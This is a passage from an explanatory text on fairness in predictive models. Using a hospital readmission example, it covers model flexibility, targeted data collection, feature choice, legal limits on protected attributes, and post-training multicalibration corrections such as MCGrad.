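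All three studies compared error rather than calibration, and calibrated scores can produce unequal error when groups differ in risk. The hospital should therefore plot both the group's loss and its average calibration gap against sample size.

### What a more flexible model changes

Suppose group A makes up 80% of patients and group B 20%, and half of each group has been in hospital before. In A, an earlier admission raises the risk of returning from 0.20 to 0.60. In B the risk is 0.40 either way. A linear model can add one amount for an earlier admission and another for belonging to group B. Least squares sets the first to 0.32 and the second to zero.

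| | True risk in A | True risk in B | Score in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier admission | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Earlier admission | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The scores are off by four points in A and 16 in B, although the average score is right for both groups. Lowering the 0.32 would help B and hurt A. This trade-off comes entirely from the model's form. If the team adds a third term for patients who are in group B and have an earlier admission, the model can give all four kinds of patient their true risk. A decision tree or a neural network could learn the same correction, as long as the features reveal who is in B.

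The model has to learn group-specific terms from the group's own patients, so in a small group these terms can add more error than they remove. With 100 patients from B in each row of the table, the estimated risks have a standard error of about five points, and the extra term is well worth including. With five in each row, the standard error is 22 points, more than the error the term was meant to remove. Chen and colleagues found in early tests that training a separate model for each group raised the error rates of both groups, since neither model could learn from the other group's cases.

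Some teams choose a simple model because people can inspect it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that this has a hidden drawback. In their model, an institution ranks applicants and admits the top fraction. Applicants' true merit depends only on their features, but fewer members of a disadvantaged group have the features that go with high merit. A simple rule ignores some features, puts everyone who matches on the others into one cell, and gives them all the cell's average score.

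They proved that every such rule that averages together people of different merit can be improved on. Another rule exists that is at least as good at every admission rate, and strictly better at some rate, on both the average merit of those admitted and the share who come from the disadvantaged group. They prove this by finding a cell that contains either disadvantaged applicants with merit above the cell's average or advantaged applicants with merit below it, and moving those applicants into a cell of their own.

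Their second result is that removing a feature can create an incentive to use group membership. Suppose a college stops reading admission essays, although students with strong essays graduate 90% of the time and the rest 50%. Of 100 advantaged applicants with the same grades, 60 have strong essays; of 100 disadvantaged ones, 30 do. Group membership adds no predictive information while the college reads the essays. Once it stops, every applicant gets a score of 0.68, which is on average 0.06 too low for the advantaged group and 0.06 too high for the disadvantaged group. The college can then improve its accuracy by scoring the groups at 0.74 and 0.62, but this lowers the scores of the 30 disadvantaged applicants whose true chance of graduating is 90%.

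This theorem shows that a better rule exists, but a team still has to find it with limited data, so a given complex model may not be fairer than a simple one. The theorem also uses a specific definition of simplicity, and a model can be easy to understand in other ways. Still, a team that prefers a short checklist because it seems fairer should first compare the checklist's calibration by group with that of a richer model.

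### When a larger model makes things worse

Extra capacity can also let a model memorise the few minority cases in its training data. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers of different sizes to tell blond hair from other colours. Blond men were rare in the training photographs, so they gave rare groups more weight. In its worst group, the smallest network misclassified 12% of training images and 26% of new ones. Networks large enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60% of new images in their worst group, even though their average error was lower.

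The large networks seem to have used gender as a shortcut for hair colour and memorised the exceptions. In simulations, this happened only when the majority was much larger than the minority and the shortcut was more informative than the true signal. When the groups were of equal size, larger models did better on every group. Discarding majority cases also helped. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small one trained on all of it.

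*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces the memorising in such networks to a small set of neurons that strongly affect training accuracy for minority examples but barely affect it for the majority. *FairDropout* (2025) also reports a large difference between training and test performance for the minority group. A team can easily check for this by comparing the group's loss on training and held-out data.

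Larger models don't always harm the worst group. In *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) used ordinary training, without extra weight for rare groups, and found no such harm on four image and text tasks. Larger pretrained models improved results for the worst group on two of them. But Sagawa and colleagues had found that ordinary training gave poor results for the worst group at every size, so results for that group can still be poor even when a larger model doesn't worsen them.

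These studies measured error rates but not calibration. However, a network that fits its training cases exactly tends to give scores near 0 or 1, so a 60% error rate on new cases would usually mean very poor calibration. A larger model is a reasonable remedy for the hospital if the team tries one and held-out loss for the group falls, but a fall in training loss is not evidence that the larger model helps.

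### How much a group gains from its own data

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled a group's loss as

group loss ≈ σ²n_g^(−p) + τ²n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training cases from the group and n is the total number. The first term is the error that only data from the group can reduce, the second is the error that data from anyone can reduce, and δ is the error that remains however much data there is. The constants σ and τ set the size of the first two terms, and p and q set how fast they shrink as data is added.

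The budget for collecting data depends heavily on the exponent p. On a task with pictures of animals and vehicles, the fitted p was about 0.5, so halving the first term would take four times as many cases. For skin images from patients aged 55 or over, p was 0.2, so it would take 32 times as many.

If p is the same for all groups, the split of a fixed collection budget that gives the lowest loss over the whole population is

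group's share of the data ∝ (γσ²)^(1/(p + 1))

where γ is the group's share of the population. Suppose the hospital can collect 3,000 new records, group B is 20% of patients, σ is the same for both groups and p = 1. The weights are √0.2 and √0.8, so B should supply a third of the records, 1,000 instead of 600. Compared with a proportional sample, the group-specific part of the loss falls by 40% for B and rises by 20% for A, and the average over all patients falls by 10%. If σ² is four times as large for B, half the records should come from B. Small groups therefore deserve more than their population share even when a team cares only about the average.

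In practice, the constants are hard to estimate. Rolf and colleagues tested the method on book reviews from two genres. They fitted the curves to a pilot sample of 5,000 reviews, then chose a split to minimise the larger of the two groups' losses. On average, this gave the worse-off group a lower loss than either equal or proportional sampling, without raising the overall loss. But across ten pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre in a new collection of 40,000 reviews ranged from almost nothing to 82%. A hospital could use such an estimate to decide whether a group needs more data, but shouldn't rely on the exact split.

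Some groups gain nothing when a model trains on more of their data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, retrained models while varying one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100% and keeping the total fixed. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for old patients whether or not its training data included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its training data included none from that source. Neither a group's scarcity in the original data nor poor initial performance on that group predicted how much it would gain.

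The distance between the model's internal representations of the two groups, for cases with the same outcome, was a better predictor. If the model already represents sick men and sick women almost identically, it can apply what it learns from one group to the other. For two large pretrained X-ray models, balancing the data by type of image raised accuracy within groups by two to three percentage points, while balancing by gender or race did little. A team can compute this distance before collecting more data. The researchers warn that someone could misuse such a result to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups. Their experiments moved a fixed number of cases between groups and measured accuracy, so they don't show that adding cases leaves calibration unchanged.

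### Borrowed and synthetic data

A hospital that has used all its own records may add another hospital's. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with 12 US hospitals, training models on 1,000 intensive care patients from one hospital and then adding 1,000 from another. At one hospital, every added source improved accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but nearly all reduced it for patients of other ethnicities.

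Adding data from another source helped when it brought the model's average prediction for the target group closer to the group's actual outcome rate. Sources with more patients from that group, a higher share of them, or patients more like the hospital's own were not reliably better. The best choice of source raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points on average, and the worst lowered it by 4.1.

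Small samples probably explain some of this volatility. At the hospital just described, only about 5% of patients were in the "other" category, so a test set of 400 would include about 20 of them, and one patient would shift the group's accuracy by five percentage points. The lack of data also makes it hard to detect a rule that works moderately well. It makes sense to treat another hospital's data as an experiment and keep it only if the group's calibration improves on enough held-out patients from the hospital that will use the model.

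Synthetic data is cheaper, but the evidence that it helps is modest. In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL*, Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2025) studied Mixup, which blends pairs of real cases. For example, blending the records of a 40-year-old who returned and an 80-year-old who didn't, weighted three to one, gives a 50-year-old with an outcome of 0.75. They trained networks to predict employment and income for 80 combinations of task, US state and year, with up to 81 groups, some tiny.

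Their score averages the percentage gain in accuracy and the percentage fall in the worst group's calibration error. Plain Mixup improved it by 1 to 3 points in nine of ten settings. If accuracy stays the same, a gain of three points means the worst group's calibration error falls by about 6%, for example from 0.200 to 0.188. In the tenth setting, where disabled people were the only group, Mixup lowered the score by 23 points. Versions designed for fairness, which balanced each training batch by group, did worse than ordinary training in the same nine settings. Mixup blends existing records, which can smooth a model's predictions but adds no new information about how a group's outcomes differ.

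### Adding features that explain the difference

Collecting more cases sometimes reveals that the features are inadequate. *Data-IQ* (2022) found that as a dataset grew, a larger share of its cases became ambiguous, because more people had matching features but different outcomes. A small sample hides this overlap because almost every record looks unique.

For patients with the same score, using a new yes-or-no feature lowers the average squared loss by s(1 − s)d², where s is the fraction of patients who have the feature and d is the difference in return rate between those who have it and those who don't. For the hidden group of patients who live alone, s is 0.5 and d is 0.4, so the loss falls by 0.04, as found earlier, and the group's 20-point error disappears. If d were 0.1, the loss would fall by only 0.0025.

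The hospital can therefore test a candidate feature on a small sample before paying to record it for everyone. When the return rate is around 40%, detecting a difference of 0.4 takes about 25 patients with the feature and 25 without it, while detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 375 in each group. The clusters with the largest errors, such as the managers in the income data, suggest which features to try.

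Measuring an existing feature more accurately can help as much as adding a new one. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (2019) showed that noisy features create gaps between groups that neither more cases nor group-specific models remove. Suppose risk depends on true blood pressure, which averages 120 in group A and 140 in an equally large group B, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. The hospital takes one reading, with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 10. The best linear estimate that ignores group moves every reading a third of the way towards the overall mean of 130, so it underestimates blood pressure in group B by 3.3 units on average. Adding a million patients with one reading each would not reduce that error, but averaging two readings per patient would reduce it to 2 units.

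Adding group membership as a feature would remove the average error, but two patients with a reading of 130 would then get different estimates, 125 and 135, depending on their group.

### Using the protected attribute itself

The college and blood pressure examples show that including a protected attribute as an input can correct a group's average score. This may be useful when groups differ in risk for reasons that nobody can measure. But it also shifts the score of every member of the group, including those to whom the reasons don't apply. A feature that captures the reason for the difference is better for both calibration and the individuals.

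Adding group membership as a feature may not help small groups, even on average. Rolf and colleagues found that when a group had few training cases, its losses could rise more steeply if the features included group membership, probably because the model had too few cases to learn what was specific to that group. And if the recorded outcome is biased, as with diabetes diagnoses, including group membership helps the model learn the bias more precisely.

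Using the attribute as a model input also creates privacy risks. An audit needs it only once, for a sample of people, but the model needs it for everyone, every time it makes a prediction, so more systems can leak it and more staff can see it. Some patients will refuse to answer, and the model then has to handle missing values that may be related to risk. Rolf and colleagues note that collecting data from specific groups can also burden them with surveillance or bypass their consent.

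In US lending, the law largely determines whether a model may use protected characteristics as features. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance. Regulation B, which implements the Act, bars creditors from considering race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction unless another law permits or requires it. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, but may not count it against applicants aged 62 or over. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed substantial changes to the regulation in November 2025, so lenders need to check the text in force.

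A US lender whose scores are too low for one racial group therefore can't fix them by adding race to the model or by fitting a separate model for that group. It generally can't ask applicants their race, except in cases such as home loans, where the regulation requires the question for monitoring. Its realistic options are better features, such as a record of rent payments, and more data on applicants like those the model misjudges.

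In the EU, the deletion rule in Article 4a of the AI Act suits an audit better than a model that needs the attribute for every prediction. A hospital would probably have to find another legal basis for using such a model.

### One group, from learning curve to remedy

In an invented example, the hospital surveys its patients and finds that those who need an interpreter return 42% of the time, although their scores average 0.30. The records don't show who these patients are. The team retrains its model on samples of different sizes, then does the same with a larger network, and measures the results for these patients on held-out data.

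| Training patients | Loss, current model | Loss, larger network | Average gap, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.266 | 0.274 | 0.12 |
| 5,000 | 0.262 | 0.266 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.260 | 0.262 | 0.12 |
| 20,000 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.12 |

Both curves level off at a loss of about 0.258, and more data of the same kind could lower the current model's loss by only 0.001. The 12-point gap hasn't changed as the training set has grown eightfold, so variance isn't the cause. The larger network has the same gap and needs more data to reach the same loss, so a lack of capacity isn't the cause either. The gap accounts for 0.12² = 0.0144 of the loss. The remaining possible cause is something the hospital doesn't record.

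Nurses suggest that many of these patients can't read their discharge instructions. The team asks 600 patients who use an interpreter whether they could read theirs. Of the 360 who couldn't, 180 returned (50%). Of the 240 who could, 72 returned (30%), exactly the rate their scores predicted. The difference of 20 percentage points has a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 28, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

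The team now has two candidate features. Recording who needs an interpreter would raise all these patients' scores to 0.42 and lower the group's loss to about 0.244. But the scores would then be 12 points too high for patients who could read the instructions and 8 points too low for those who couldn't. Recording whether patients could read the instructions would give scores of 0.30 for those who could and 0.50 for those who couldn't, and lower the loss to 0.234. The group's average would still be correct, and the model would not need data on anyone's language, which is closely tied to national origin.

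The hospital chooses the second feature, which may also help patients nobody had listed as a group, such as people with poor eyesight, if they return more often for the same reason. The team still has to retrain the model and repeat the audit on new patients. If the hospital also starts translating its instructions, return rates should fall, and the team will need data on outcomes after the change to keep the scores correct.

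## Correcting predictions after training

In the last example, the hospital had to retrain its model to use a new feature. A hospital that bought its model can't retrain it, but it can adjust the model's scores, for instance by adding 0.20 for patients who couldn't read their discharge instructions. This kind of post-processing needs only the scores, the patients' features and some held-out patients with known outcomes. It can be enough to correct the scores if the features identify the people whose scores are wrong and the held-out data include plenty of them.

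### One adjustment for everyone

The simplest corrections use only the model's score. Platt scaling multiplies each score's log-odds by one number and adds another, choosing both to minimise cross-entropy on held-out data. If a model is overconfident, the multiplier might be 0.5, which turns a score of 0.90 into 0.75 when the added number is zero. The method needs little data because it fits only two numbers, but it can correct only errors that the same scaling and shift of every score's log-odds would fix.

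Isotonic regression is more flexible. It replaces each score with the observed rate at that score, but where a higher score has a lower rate than the score below it, it gives both scores their combined rate. Suppose 100 patients have each of the scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and their return rates are 5%, 18%, 14% and 35%. The corrected scores are 0.05, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.35.

Either method can help every group when the predictions for all groups are wrong in the same way. If a hospital counted each return five times in training, its model would overstate everyone's risk, and one adjustment would correct most of the error. A team should therefore try isotonic regression first, then repeat the audit by group.

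Neither method can help when two groups have opposite errors at the same score. In the hospital's first table, among patients with a score of 0.20, 15% of group A and 40% of group B return. The overall rate at that score is 20%, so isotonic regression leaves the score unchanged. Any other function of the score would also give both groups the same prediction, which can't be right for both.

### Find a gap, shift the scores, repeat

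The original algorithm, from *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, corrects one group and one range of scores at a time. It searches a list of groups for a score range in which the average score differs from the observed rate by more than the tolerance. It shifts those patients' scores by the difference, then repeats the search with the new scores until it finds no such range. It skips any combination of group and range with too few people.

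Suppose 400 patients all have a score of 0.40, and the list contains two overlapping groups, women and over-75s.

| Patients | Return rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 older women | 70% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 100 older men | 50% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 100 younger women | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100 younger men | 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
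| Excess loss | | 0.0250 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 | 0 |

In round 1, the algorithm finds that 120 of the 200 over-75s (60%) return, and raises their scores to 0.60. In round 2, it checks the women who now have a score of 0.60. These are the 100 women over 75, of whom 70% return, so it raises their scores to 0.70.

That second correction creates a new error. The over-75s who still have a score of 0.60 are now all men, and only 50% of them return, so a third round lowers their scores to 0.50. The search has to be repeated because the groups overlap. Okoroafor points out that recalibrating each group separately fails when they do. Here it would give older women a score of 0.60 as over-75s and 0.55 as women, and both are too low.

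### Why the corrections come to an end

The algorithm can't keep undoing its earlier corrections forever, because every correction lowers the average squared loss. Each correction lowers it by the share of patients corrected times the square of the gap, by the argument behind the loss-reduction lemma. Round 1 corrected half the patients by 0.20, so it lowered the loss by 0.5 × 0.20² = 0.02.

Suppose the hospital corrects only gaps of at least 0.05 that affect at least 1% of its patients. Each correction then lowers the loss by at least 0.000025. The loss starts at 0.200 and cannot fall below zero, so the algorithm can make at most 8,000 corrections.

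The paper's general limit is on the order of 1/(α³λγ) corrections, where α is the tolerance, λ the width of a score range and γ the smallest group's share of the population. This limit doesn't depend on the number of groups, though a longer list makes each search slower.

### Why they can fit chance

The argument above assumes that each group's true return rate is known. In practice, the algorithm estimates it from a sample. Correcting a group of n patients using their observed rate p removes the true gap but adds a random error with variance of about p(1 − p)/n. For a return rate of 30%, a correction based on 25 patients improves the scores of new patients, on average, only if the true gap exceeds 9 percentage points. With 400 patients, the gap has to exceed about 2 points.

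As in an audit, searching for the largest gaps makes this worse. Each correction also changes the scores, and the new scores determine which sets of patients the procedure examines next. A team can't list these sets in advance, so the usual statistical guarantees for a fixed list of comparisons don't apply.

One solution is to use fresh patients in every round, but that takes an enormous amount of data. The original paper instead puts a filter between the algorithm and the sample. The algorithm submits a group's average score, and the filter either confirms that it is close enough to the group's true rate or returns a slightly noisy estimate of that rate. Hiding the details of the sample limits how closely the corrections can fit chance patterns in it. The technique comes from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics without exposing anyone's record.

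Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the filter reduces the number of cases needed from 1/(α⁶γ⁶) to 1/(α^5.5 γ^1.5). For a tolerance (α) of 0.1 and groups of at least 20% (γ = 0.2), that is about 4,400 times fewer. The number still rises steeply as the tolerance shrinks. When multicalibration error is summed over all scores, as in the accounting Okoroafor cites, halving the tolerance multiplies the cases needed by 128 for the original algorithm but only by 8 for Okoroafor's own.

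A simpler safeguard is to split the held-out data. In the version Ye and Li analyse, the algorithm uses one part to propose corrections and the other to measure the gaps those corrections address. They prove that the usual rule, stopping when the largest measured gap is small enough, does give multicalibration.

### Boosted trees that see the current score

MCGrad, the method that Meta uses, replaces the list of groups with a list of features. It relies on gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the ones before it. Tax and colleagues describe these steps:

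1. Add each patient's current score to the data as an extra feature.
2. Train boosted trees on all the features to adjust the log-odds.
3. Multiply the result by a fitted constant, usually close to 1, because boosting takes deliberately small steps.
4. Measure the loss on patients kept out of the fitting. If it has fallen, go back to step 1 with the new scores. If it has risen, return to the previous round's scores and stop.

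After finding the best number of rounds, MCGrad refits them on all the available data. If the first round raises the loss in step 4, MCGrad leaves the original scores unchanged.

The extra feature lets the trees correct errors that depend on both group and score. With three splits, a tree can pick out patients over 75 with an earlier admission and a score below 0.30, and raise only their scores. Nobody has to specify that group beforehand, which matters because Tax and colleagues found that many engineers struggled to define the groups they should protect.

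Splitting on the score also makes overfitting easier. Among patients with very low scores, a small sample may contain nobody who returned, and a tree could then push their scores almost to zero. MCGrad therefore requires the sum of f(1 − f) in each leaf of a tree to be at least 20. A leaf needs about 83 patients if their scores are 0.40, and about 2,000 if their scores are 0.01.

### Results on public data

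Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets, starting from logistic regression. They measured the worst group's error relative to chance variation, as in the audit section. They used a large set of automatically generated groups and a short list defined by attributes such as race and age. The table gives the average fall in this error.

| Correction | Generated groups | Listed groups |
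|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
| Two-level trees | 12% | 51% |
| Original algorithm | 1% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |

The two-level trees and the original algorithm used the list of groups, while MCGrad used only the features that defined them. MCGrad still did slightly better on the listed groups and far better on unlisted ones. Isotonic regression gave the best overall calibration but improved calibration within groups much less, as expected of a method that uses only the score.

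The reduction in error varied widely around the average. It was 93% on an employment dataset with 3.2 million people, 4% on the 30,000 credit card accounts and about 3% on the medical survey with 11,000 records. Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict those of Hansen and co-authors, who found that isotonic regression was often competitive with multicalibration algorithms. But MCGrad also gained little on these two small datasets, which both studies used, so the amount of data may explain much of the disagreement.

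The starting model also matters. Adding MCGrad to logistic regression cut the average log loss (another name for cross-entropy) by about 10%, but MCGrad is a much more flexible model than logistic regression. A team might have got some of this improvement by training boosted trees from the start.

### Results at Meta

The deployment results are a harder test, because Meta's engineers had already trained those models for live use. On one platform, all 27 models were boosted trees with Platt scaling. In live tests, MCGrad did significantly better than these versions for 24 of the 27 models, and the corrected versions replaced them. For four models with exact figures, the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, rose by 1.4% to 33.4%.

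On a second platform, MCGrad lowered log loss for 88.7% of 120 models, with a median change of -1.4%, and reduced overall calibration error for 86%. In a later batch of 65 models, it lowered log loss for 80.3%, with a median fall of 0.9%.

These gains show that correction after training could still reduce loss in models already trained to minimise it. In the 27 models with Platt scaling, that simple adjustment of the score had already made the easiest improvements. The modest median gains also show that ordinary training can work well, since half the models on the second platform had little left to gain. The deployment figures cover overall loss, ranking and calibration, so they don't show how much any particular group benefited.

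Some models got worse. In the later batch, log loss rose by at least 1.75% and calibration error by at least 26% in the worst tenth. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that deteriorated on this platform and traced most cases to data setup mistakes, such as training and test sets drawn from different populations. Early stopping can't catch such a mismatch, because it checks the correction only on data from the population used for fitting.

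### One pass or many rounds

The two-level trees in the table come from *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles*. Each tree can split patients by whether their score exceeds some value and by whether they belong to a listed group. A sum of these trees can shift each group's predictions by a different amount at each score, so the method fits the trees in a single pass. Its guarantee depends on loss saturation, meaning that a second pass would barely lower the squared loss. If the reduction would be at most 0.0001, the multicalibration error is at most 0.01, plus an allowance for rounding the scores.

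The method doesn't require choosing score ranges during fitting, a choice that can heavily affect the results of older methods. The table shows the worst group's calibration error on three tasks. "One group at a time" refers to an algorithm closely related to the original, run with between 10 and 100 score ranges.

| Task | Uncorrected | Multiaccuracy only | One group at a time | Two-level trees |
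|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.291 | 0.169 | 0.239 to 0.279 | 0.089 |
| Income above $50,000 | 0.282 | 0.094 | 0.182 to 0.260 | 0.087 |
| Toxic comments | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.065 to 0.091 | 0.025 |

A team can get the correction in the multiaccuracy column from a single linear model. On the income data, it did almost as well as the trees, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. On the other two tasks, the trees cut the remaining error by roughly half or more.

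MCGrad needed more than a single pass. When Tax and colleagues limited it to one round, the multicalibration error more than doubled on 6 of the 11 datasets. On four of the largest datasets, the best number of rounds was between 20 and 35. The two findings may be compatible, because the two-level trees correct only a fixed list of groups, while MCGrad searches for errors in any region its features can describe.

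*On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) explains why repeating the process works. Each round removes the errors in the regions defined by the previous round's scores. Any remaining error comes from the change in the scores since then, so it shrinks as the changes shrink. The paper proves that the smallest change over T rounds falls at least as fast as 1/√T, so running four times as many rounds halves the guaranteed upper limit on the error.

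That result applies to the data used for fitting. On held-out data from five datasets, the error fell at first but later rose on some of them, by up to about a third on the smaller ones. With standard settings, the error was lowest within two rounds on the three datasets of at most 2,000 cases, and at around round six on the two with more than 20,000. The theory suggests a similar pattern, with the useful number of rounds growing as the cube root of the sample size. Five datasets are too few to confirm that rule, but the results are a good reason to choose the number of rounds using held-out data.

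Globus-Harris and Livni Navon show that if the correction step can add any multiple of an auditor function to the scores, the result is multiaccurate. To reach multicalibration, the step must also be able to limit the change to a range of scores, so the current score has to be one of the features. They also prove that the standard guarantee applies only once the final scores are rounded to a limited set of values. Without rounding, almost every patient could have a unique score, and the calibration error at each exact score could be very large.

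A more flexible step can give the same guarantee with a much lower limit on the number of steps. Suppose a team rounds predictions to 20 score ranges and wants a multicalibration error of at most 0.10. If each step can change the predictions in only one range, the team has to continue until no step lowers the loss by more than 0.00000625. If a step can raise predictions in some ranges and lower them in others, the team can stop once no step lowers the loss by more than 0.0025. Starting from the hospital's loss of 0.200, this reduces the limit from 32,000 steps to 80. But a more flexible step is also harder to learn from limited data, so the method doesn't necessarily need fewer cases.

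### What a correction costs

The first drawback is that the correction needs its own data. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 patients and sets aside 2,000 to fit the correction. A group that makes up 5% of those 2,000 has 100 members, or 20 in each of five score ranges. At a return rate of 30%, the observed rate in each range would typically be off by 10 percentage points. The team could instead shift all of the group's predictions by the same amount, with a typical error of under 5 points, but that would miss errors that vary with the score.

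Those 2,000 patients might have been more useful for training the original model. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon ask whether holding back data for the correction is worthwhile, given evidence from Hansen and co-authors that it often isn't for tabular data. A team can avoid most of this loss of training data by splitting the data into five parts and scoring each part with a model trained on the other four. It can then fit the correction to all 10,000 scores and apply it to a model trained on all the patients. The team still needs separate patients for the final audit, because testing the correction on the patients used to fit it would make it look better than it is.

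A correction may also reduce accuracy. In theory it shouldn't raise the squared loss by much, and the original paper limits the rise to six times the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.05, that limit is 0.30, which is too high to be of much practical use because it exceeds the hospital's entire loss. In the tests by Tax and colleagues, the original algorithm lowered the area under the precision-recall curve by an average of 5%. Rounding the scores discards real differences between patients, and overfitting adds further errors.

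Ye and Li describe this as a trade-off between calibration and loss, and find that early stopping is central to controlling it. In their simulations with a numerical outcome and groups defined by gender and ethnicity, a random forest often had a lower squared error than a linear model but larger average errors within groups. Correcting the random forest can reduce these group errors while keeping most of its accuracy, whereas switching to the linear model would reduce accuracy for everyone.

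Choosing settings also takes effort. Tax and colleagues found that engineers would adopt a method only if it worked without tuning, so the researchers chose MCGrad's default settings by testing combinations on 35 of Meta's datasets. A hospital's data may be quite different from Meta's, so the hospital should test those defaults before relying on them.

### When the features or the labels are at fault

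A correction can use only the features available to it. In the example of patients who live alone, the original algorithm would find no gap in any recorded group and stop before the first round.

Adding group membership to the correction would solve this, but it raises the same privacy and legal problems as adding it to the model. A team can still correct predictions for groups defined by permitted features, and *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* notes that the groups in multicalibration need not depend on sensitive attributes.

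Faulty labels are more dangerous, because a correction based on them can make good scores worse. In the earlier example of two equally ill groups, a model that predicted illness correctly would score everyone 0.40. A correction based on recorded returns would lower the second group's scores to 0.24, and the whole group would lose its follow-up care.

A team can adjust for incomplete labels if it knows how they are incomplete. Futami and Ishida use their formulas for incomplete labels in the same loop of finding a gap and shifting scores. In the example, the hospital would need to know what fraction of ill patients in each group go elsewhere, which it can't learn from its own records.
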